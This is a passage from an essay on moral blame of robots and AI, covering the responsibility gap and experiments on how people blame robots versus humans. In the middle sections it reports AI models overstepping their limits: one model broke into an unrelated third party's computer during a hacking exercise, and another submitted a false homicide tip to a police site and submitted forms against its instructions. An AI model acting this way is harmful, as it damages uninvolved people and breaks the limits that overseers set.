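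Whether the capacities in the 2021 claim are enough therefore depends on what blame involves. If blaming an agent means holding that it deserves to suffer, or resenting its ill will, they are not enough for a robot without feelings. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* still took a strict view in 2026, requiring consciousness and emotions such as guilt. If blame is criticism that calls on an agent to explain itself and do better, a robot with those capacities would be a fit target as long as it could also learn from the criticism.

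### The responsibility gap

The responsibility gap is the worry that a robot can cause serious harm for which nobody is responsible, because neither the robot nor the people behind it are fit targets of blame. Since Aristotle, philosophers have held that agents are responsible only for what they control and knowingly do. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* explains that people who hand decisions over to a learning machine give up some control and knowledge, since they no longer make each decision and even the programmers may not know what the machine will do after it has learned. Pooling the blame does not obviously help, because the designers, owners and users together may still lack the control and knowledge that each lacks alone. Andreas Matthias drew attention to this problem in 2004, and Sparrow's aircraft is an example of it.

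Some philosophers have proposed to fill the gap by treating people and their machines as one hybrid agent, in which the machine is partly responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this because they think something that cannot be a moral agent cannot be even partly responsible. John Danaher discusses another option, which is to make commanding officers strictly liable for any improper harm their robots do, whether or not the officers were at fault. He also warns that people who want someone to punish may blame a scapegoat.

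The gap is often narrower than it looks, because people can foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular one. The owner of a large, excitable dog doesn't know whom it will knock over, but she knows she should keep it on a lead near a playground. Likewise, the makers of the delivery robot may know that it has trouble recognising wheelchairs even if they can't predict its route on a given night.

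Companies sometimes describe their own models in the language of blame. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took part in a hacking exercise. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, it accidentally broke its target, which made the task impossible, and tried eight times to quit. When it could not, it looked for another way to finish. A configuration error had given it internet access, although its instructions said it had none. It found an outside party's computer, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in. SC Media reports that Anthropic attributed incidents of this kind to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

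Recklessness ordinarily means taking a risk that one is aware of. The model considered that the target might be an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning passages, so "careless" seems more accurate here than "reckless". Calling the model either one is a criticism of how it reasoned, and one can accept that criticism without thinking that the model deserves to suffer. The people who set up the exercise had also left the internet connection open and given the model no way to quit. A lawyer who spoke to SC Media raised the prospect of criminal liability for AI companies.

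### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from the same year shows how people assign blame when a software agent violates a serious norm. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the page's form. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the supposed witness recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Search Engine Journal reports that the page did not describe a suspect and that the model had left the contact details blank.

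The tip clearly violated a norm, and the model caused the violation, but it is less clear whether it did so intentionally. It meant to submit the form, but Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that it was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If that is right, the deception was unintentional, and blame would depend on whether the model should have prevented it and could have done so. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A human assistant would know without instruction that inventing a witness in a murder case is wrong. A model that can write a plausible witness statement can probably also recognise a real police form, so it may well have been able to stop.

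The same model made a simpler mistake in another evaluation. Its instructions were to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. This mistake looks much more like the delivery robot's collision in the corridor.

The police directed their criticism at Anthropic. In a statement that Fortune quotes, they called on technology companies to take all necessary steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* (2026) quotes them calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of the delay came from Anthropic's failure to notice the tip, which it discovered on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It notified the police nine days later. The police site had marked the tip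 as spam, so investigators never received it.

This case shows little sign of a responsibility gap. Nobody at Anthropic chose to send the tip or knew about it at the time. But the company had let a model act on live websites picked at random, with no rule against submitting forms, and it could have foreseen that the model would eventually send something false to someone who would take it seriously. It could also have checked the records sooner. Preventability requires both an obligation and a capacity to prevent the harm, and the company had both much more clearly than the model did.

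Criminal law fits the case less well. Pennsylvania makes it an offence for "a person" to knowingly give false reports to the police, according to KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*. The model is presumably not a person under that law, and the people at Anthropic did not know about the report.

Anthropic shut down the testing process, added a check to future tests and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, the company said it was also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, describe the government's response, which likewise placed the new duty on companies. Reprimanding Claude Haiku 4.5 would have achieved very little, because a reprimand in one conversation does not change the model's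 weights. Blame could change the model's behaviour only by changing how people train and test it.

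## What people assume when they judge robots

The Philadelphia police blamed a company for its model's false tip. But in experiments, most people blame the robot itself when researchers ask how much blame it deserves. Komatsu and colleagues' claim, read as a psychological one, is that these people assume the robot has certain capacities. If so, people who think a robot lacks those capacities should refuse to blame it, but some of them should still be willing to say what it may or may not do.

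### Refusing to judge the robot

Komatsu and colleagues looked for such refusals with a story set in a coal mine. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is inspecting a rail switch when a train with four miners on board loses its brakes. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If the agent switches it onto a side rail, they will live, but the train will kill one miner working there who can't hear it coming. Participants said whether it was morally permissible to switch the train, and explained why. Then they learned what the agent had done, rated its blame on a slider and explained their rating.

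The researchers did not ask participants whether it makes sense to judge a robot at all, but some participants questioned this in their written explanations. They wrote, for example, that it was just a robot or that the blame belonged to its designers. The researchers call this disqualification. They found the cases by searching the explanations for keywords and checking the results by hand.

| Experiment | People who judged the robot | Disqualified it when explaining the norm judgment | Disqualified it when explaining blame |
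| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Japan) | 240 | 17 | 37 |
| 2 (Japan and the United States) | 703 | 31 | 128 |

Disqualification was about twice as common for blame as for norms in the first experiment, and four times as common in the second. The psychological claim predicts a difference in this direction. But even when explaining blame, more than four in five participants did not object to judging a robot. More participants may have had doubts, since someone can think the question is silly and answer it without saying so.

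The claim also predicts that anyone who thinks a robot cannot even follow a norm will refuse to blame it, because blame presupposes that ability and more. In the first experiment, 17 people disqualified the robot on the norm question and 37 on the blame question. Since 39 did so at least once, 15 did so both times (17 + 37 − 39). Only two people disqualified it on the norm question but not on the blame question, which fits the prediction well.

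The second experiment fits it less well. There, 151 people disqualified the robot at least once, so only 31 + 128 − 151 = 8 did so both times, and 23 objected to the norm question alone. (The paper's percentages for each country imply a number nearer 12.) Perhaps these people saw no need to repeat an objection they had already typed.

### Japan and the United States

The second experiment used a more gruesome version of the story, in which the agent can stop the train by opening a chute and dropping a heavy load onto the tracks, but a worker would also fall through and die. The researchers ran this version at the same time with Japanese students and with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

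Among participants who judged the robot, 74 of 396 Japanese (19%) and 77 of 307 Americans (25%) disqualified it. In the first experiment, 16% of Japanese participants did so, compared with an average of 32% in three earlier American studies. Komatsu and colleagues had expected a difference because many writers hold that people in Japan see robots as helpers similar to humans, while Americans see them as alien. The countries differed only over blame; participants in both disqualified the robot equally rarely when explaining norm judgments.

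Age and education, rather than culture, could account for part of the gap, because the Japanese students in the second experiment were 21 years old on average and the Americans were 37.

If people disqualify robots because they think robots lack certain capacities, then a difference in the capacities people attribute to robots should explain the gap between the two countries. On scales from 1 to 10, Japanese participants did rate robots higher on agency (7.3 against 6.0) and on the capacity for experiences such as fear and pain (3.5 against 2.2), but these ratings did not predict the difference in disqualification. This is some evidence against the psychological claim, though the measure of agency was poor. It combined answers about memory, intelligence and self-control, which did not correlate well with each other, and it did not cover whether a robot can weigh reasons.

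Norm judgments also varied between the countries. In the chute story, 51% of Japanese participants thought it permissible for the robot to intervene and only 40% for the human, while the American figures were almost the same (55% and 57%). Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this difference from earlier work on relationships. People in Japan tend to keep the same social ties for life, which may make them more reluctant to sacrifice someone, and a robot has no such ties. The results only partly support the prediction, because in the first experiment Japanese participants favoured intervention by the robot over intervention by the human no more than Americans had in an earlier study.

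### Questions about actions and questions about agents

There is a simpler reason why people might mention a robot's limitations more often when they explain blame. A blame judgment is about an agent, so people have to say something about the agent to explain it. Someone who thinks the robot may switch the train can just say that four lives outweigh one, because a norm judgment is about an action.

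Suppose a hospital visitor says that the delivery robot must stay out of isolation rooms, and later says that it deserves little blame for going in. If asked to explain, she will justify the rule by talking about infection, but she will justify the lack of blame by talking about the robot, and may well say that it is only a machine. Her beliefs about the robot could have been the same both times.

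Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report results that favour this explanation. In three online experiments with a total of almost 2,000 Americans, participants read about a dilemma in the mine and what the agent did. They then judged whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame the agent deserved. These are the percentages who rejected artificial agents as targets of each judgment:

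| Experiment | Wrongness | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 23% |

The questions about wrongness and blame both followed the same deliberate decision and concerned it. In Malle's account, people consider an agent's mental states when they call its action wrong, so a wrongness judgment should presuppose nearly as much about the agent as blame does. But only about half as many people objected to judging wrongness as to assigning blame. Malle and Scheutz explain this gap by saying that wrongness is more a judgment of actions, while blame is a judgment of agents. The same explanation would also explain the gap between norms and blame, without assuming that norms presuppose less about a robot.

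Question order is another problem. In the experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, the norm question always came first, so participants had longer to grow impatient with the idea of a morally responsible repair robot before answering the blame question.

Researchers could separate the explanations by asking people a question about the robot unrelated to fault, such as how reliable it is, and seeing whether they mention its lack of a conscience just as often. A more direct test would be to have one group judge only norms and another judge only blame, then ask both what they think the robot can do. If the psychological claim is right, nearly everyone willing to blame the robot will say it can weigh reasons, while some of those willing to give it rules will deny this. The disqualification counts are compatible with the claim but are weak evidence for it.

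### Choice

Researchers can also measure or vary what people believe about an agent, and then see whether blame changes. Monroe, Dillon and Malle (2014) did this in the study of humans, cyborgs and robots that linked blame to choice. Their second experiment, which Brown University describes, had 124 participants and used four agents to separate the ability to choose from the possession of a soul:

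| | Can choose | Cannot choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a soul | Ordinary human | Human whose thoughts cannot control his actions |
| Has no soul | Cyborg with a human brain | Robot |

About two thirds of the participants believed in souls, but whether an agent had one made no difference to how much they blamed it. According to In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics*, how much choice participants thought an agent had accounted for 52% of the variation in how much they blamed it. For comparison, scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, account for about 30% of the variation in American students' first-year grades.

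This strong correlation shows that people blame an agent more if they think it has more choice. If blame strictly presupposed choice, people who deny that a robot can choose should not blame it at all. A participant who doubts that the robot can choose but still sets the blame slider at 10 out of 100 fits the correlation and is a counterexample to the strict claim. The evidence therefore supports a graded version of the claim better than an all-or-nothing one.

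People can also agree that blame requires choice but disagree about whether a robot can choose. Monroe and colleagues describe experiments by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) in which someone controls a person's behaviour by manipulating her brain. People usually deny that she acted freely or was responsible, and their answers depend on whether they think the manipulation bypassed her ability to choose.

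Something similar may explain why some participants wrote that a robot merely follows its program and that its programmers deserve the blame. They may think the program bypasses any choice the robot could make. Other participants may think the robot chooses through its program, and so blame the robot. Both groups can still assume that blame requires choice.

### Knowledge and outcomes

Most of these stories concern deliberate violations, but the one in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) is closer to an accident. Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each of the 513 participants read that Jarvis was either an employee, a robot with artificial intelligence, or a subcontractor called "Jarvis Ltd." The story also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether a dry season made many people ill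 or heavy rain removed the danger.

Stuart and Kneer expected people to judge the human most harshly and the robot least harshly, because they thought people would hesitate to say that a robot knows anything. But people rated the action about equally wrong whether the employee, the company or the robot did it. Jarvis's knowledge explained about 19% of the variation in these ratings that the other factors left unexplained, while the outcome explained only about 2%. Knowledge mattered about as much for the robot as for the human.

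*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) seriously challenges the claim. It describes more than 80 randomised experiments, from which researchers concluded that people judge humans largely by their intentions and machines largely by outcomes. If so, a hospital visitor might blame the delivery robot simply because a patient got hurt, without assuming anything about its reasons or choices. But in the groundwater story, people did care about what the robot knew. Perhaps people rely on outcomes when a story doesn't describe the machine's state of mind, and use that information when it does.

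Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants also blamed agents who violated norms more than agents who complied. The difference was apparently the same for humans and machines. In another experiment, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever of them was the machine. A visitor who blames the delivery robot for a collision may therefore put less blame on the nurse who sent it. This may be one reason people worry that companies will use robots as scapegoats.

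None of these experiments varied whether a robot could have prevented an accident. The Jarvis story comes nearest, since an agent that does not know about the pollution has no reason to prevent it, but a robot that did not know might still have been able to test the fertiliser first. In a cleaner test, some participants would read that the delivery robot's brakes had failed without warning and others that they were working, with the same injury in both cases. If people who blame a robot for an accident assume it could have prevented the accident, the failed brakes should remove most of the blame.

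### Capacities that the story supplies

What people assume about a robot is hard to separate from what the researchers told them. In the mine story, the robot "recognizes" that four miners will die and "decides" what to do, and in the Jarvis story, the robot can make his own decisions. Participants who blame these robots may be accepting these descriptions, and might not credit a real machine with the same abilities.

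*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) shows that describing a robot in mental terms can affect how people judge it. In seven experiments, participants read about actions by a robot or a human that had good or bad consequences. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. The pattern reversed when the researchers removed the mental terms and clarified the question about responsibility. People then gave both robots and humans more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones, and considered the good consequences more intentional. The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations unless the story mentions a guilty state of mind.

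Because the researchers changed the question as well as the description, the mental terms may not fully explain the reversal. But the reversal is still a reason to distrust any single figure for how much people blame robots. A newspaper that writes "the robot ignored the patient" could well produce more blame than one that writes "the robot did not stop".

### Feelings

Some participants who refuse to blame a robot mention that it lacks moral emotions or conscious thought. People who do blame a robot may therefore assume that it can feel something. If so, the list in the 2021 claim is too short even on the psychological reading.

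Some people apparently blame a robot without assuming that it has feelings. In the third experiment by Malle and Scheutz, participants gave robots very low ratings for the capacity to feel fear, pain or pleasure, and moderate ratings for self-control, thought and memory. About three quarters of those who judged an artificial agent still accepted it as a target of blame.

Feelings do affect other judgments about robots. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave participants background stories about robots and humans who had done something wrong. Participants credited a robot with more moral knowledge if its story described emotional or physical feelings. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies of decisions about driving, law, medicine and war. People did not want machines to make these decisions, partly because they thought machines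 lacked a complete mind. But people can object to letting a robot make a decision and still blame it for deciding badly, just as a patient's family may think a trainee should not have been operating and still blame him for a careless mistake.

### Blame for doing nothing

The mine experiments have produced one more surprise. In 2015, Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a human much more for sacrificing one miner than for letting four die, whereas for a robot the two decisions drew more similar amounts of blame. Later experiments looked for the same pattern. These are average blame ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, where "intervenes" means sacrificing one person to save four:

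| Experiment | Human intervenes | Robot intervenes | Human does nothing | Robot does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malle and colleagues (2015), Experiment 2 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, Experiment 1, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

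In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing (23.7 against 14.3), but not for intervening. This gap did not vary reliably between Japan and the United States, though it was not statistically significant in the American half of the sample alone. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu, which used different methods, had not found the pattern either.

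In the two older experiments in the table, people blamed the robot far less than the human for intervening, but this difference is absent from the 2021 experiments. The change may be partly due to how researchers treat participants who reject the robot as a target of blame. These participants often set the slider to zero, which lowers the robot's average. Komatsu and colleagues removed them before comparing blame, whereas the averages from Malle and Scheutz include them.

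The difference for inaction in the second 2021 experiment is modest, at 0.36 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who rated the robot would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen participant who rated the human only about 60% of the time. Komatsu and colleagues also cite American studies, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people blamed humans and robots differently only when the agent did nothing.

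### Using one miner to save four

In most versions of the story, the single miner's death is a side effect of saving the others. Scheutz and Malle tested a version in which his death is part of the means. If the agent diverts the train, it hits the miner, and the impact slows the train and saves the four people on board. Participants blamed agents more for diverting the train (41.6) than for doing nothing (21.5), and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a robot.

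One interpretation is that people hold humans and robots to the same standard on using a person as a means. The researchers are cautious about this interpretation. Their story also emphasized the lives saved more than the original story did, with phrases such as "can be saved", and the original was ambiguous enough that some readers may have taken the death as a means there too.

The experiment was also small, with 199 participants in four groups, or about 50 in each. If the true difference in blame for inaction were as large as in the second 2021 experiment, and ratings varied as much, a study of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting it. The null result therefore does not show that the difference disappears when the death is a means.

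The experiment also found that people judge a robot differently when they have just judged a human. Of those who judged the robot first, 33% thought it was wrong for the robot to divert the train, compared with 24% of those who had already judged the human. Judging a robot first had a larger effect on how people judged the human. When people judged him first, 14% called his inaction wrong, but 35% did after judging a robot that had done nothing. Scheutz and Malle suggest that standing by may look like passive machine behaviour once people have a machine to compare it with.

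### Do people hold robots to a different norm?

If people believe that a robot ought to save the greater number but a human is only permitted to, then only the robot violates a norm by doing nothing. That would explain why people blame the robot more, even if they assume that it and the human have the same capacities.

Komatsu and colleagues partly answer this by looking at participants who had said that intervening was permissible and then learned that the agent did nothing. Within this group, participants in both countries still blamed the robot nearly 17 points more than the human. The researchers reason that these participants regarded inaction as a norm violation whether the agent was a robot or a human.

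Permitting an action is different from requiring it. A surgeon is permitted to work on Christmas Day, but she violates no norm by staying at home. A participant who thinks that a human may open the chute but a robot must would answer "permissible" in both cases. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask what the agent is required to do. The drone-strike experiments came closer to doing this, and participants blamed the pilot and the machines differently despite holding them to similar norms. A difference in norms is therefore unlikely to fully explain the difference in blame.

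People do not always want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about a rescue at sea in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably if it rescued one innocent victim than if it rescued two people who had caused the accident. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, participants judged human lifeguards no more harshly for one choice than for the other.

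### Excusing a human

Komatsu and colleagues propose that the difference in blame for inaction may have more to do with humans than with robots. People can imagine standing at the switch, knowing they would have to kill one man to save four others. They understand why someone would be unable to do it, so they blame that person less for not acting. They may not understand a robot's inaction in the same way, so they don't reduce its blame.

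This fits the Path Model, in which an agent's reasons can reduce blame for an intentional violation, and the latitude people gave the human lifeguards. It fits the oldest results less well, because in those people blamed the human *more* than the robot for intervening. If sympathy for someone facing a terrible choice reduces blame, people should also blame a repairman less when he chose to save four people. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine themselves refusing to kill than pulling the switch.

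The proposal can mean either that people cannot imagine what conflict a robot faces or that they believe it faces none. Malle and Scheutz lean towards the second reading. They suggest that a picture of a mechanical robot makes people think of something rational and little affected by guilt, and a robot like that would have no excuse for hesitating.

The two versions have different consequences for the claim that blame presupposes weighing reasons. Someone who believes that the robot coolly compared one life with four and got the answer wrong assumes that it weighed reasons. Someone who doesn't know why the robot did nothing might blame it without assuming that it weighed anything.

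Researchers could test which version is right by letting the robot explain itself. Suppose it says it would not kill a man who was in no danger. If blame then falls to the human's level, people had probably missed the robot's reasons. If blame stays high, they probably think this reason should not have influenced a machine. Komatsu and colleagues recommend studying how a robot's explanations affect blame.

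### Other kinds of violation

Outside the mine, people sometimes blame machines more than humans and sometimes less. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites several studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one study with the same result and another in which participants held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. People seem less outraged when an AI discriminates than when a human does. When a service robot makes a mistake, people blame the firm more than the robot.

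Even in trolley problems, the extra blame is not always limited to inaction. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Yuyan Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed an AI more than a human whichever decision it made. The excuse proposal would need to cover both decisions to explain this result.

In medical cases, people's judgments also depend on the particular decision. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes experiments in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's. Yet they allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. A general dislike of machines making decisions would not produce this pattern. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* concludes that the evidence on human and machine blame is mixed and seems to depend strongly on context.

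This matters less for the psychological claim than it may seem to. The claim is about what people assume when they blame a robot, not whether they blame it more or less than a human. Two people could both assume that a car can choose, but only one might blame it more than a human driver, because she expects better of machines.

### Imagined robots and real ones

In nearly all these experiments, participants judged a robot they had only read about in a paragraph of text. Komatsu and colleagues showed people six pictures after the chute story and asked which was closest to the robot they had imagined. All the Japanese participants picked one, and they chose machine-like robots relatively more often than the Americans did. About one American in ten had not imagined any particular robot. So people who gave the same amount of blame may have been blaming quite different things.

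Malle and Scheutz tested whether a robot's appearance matters by illustrating the same text with either a mechanical or a humanoid robot. In their first experiment, people blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for inaction than for action, but blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points less for inaction than for action, which is closer to how people judge a human. The result would be important if it held up, because a company could then change how people blame its robot by giving it a face. But the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant, and a second experiment with 941 participants did not find the original difference between the mechanical robot and the human. The results of a third experiment went in the same direction as those of the first, though again only weakly for the illustrated robots.

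Most participants were also answering online, for a small payment, about a situation they will never face. Malle and Scheutz expected responses to change as people learned more about real robots. Someone who has worked beside a delivery robot for a year has seen it stop for trolleys and get stuck in lifts, so they know what it can do without relying on a description in a story.

In a study by Kahn and colleagues (2012), forty students each spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which then wrongly told them they had not done well enough in a game to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least partly accountable. That is close to the two thirds of participants who were willing to blame a robot in the earlier American dilemma experiments, even though Robovie was real and the harm was trivial. The students held Robovie less accountable than they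 would have held a person, but more than a vending machine.
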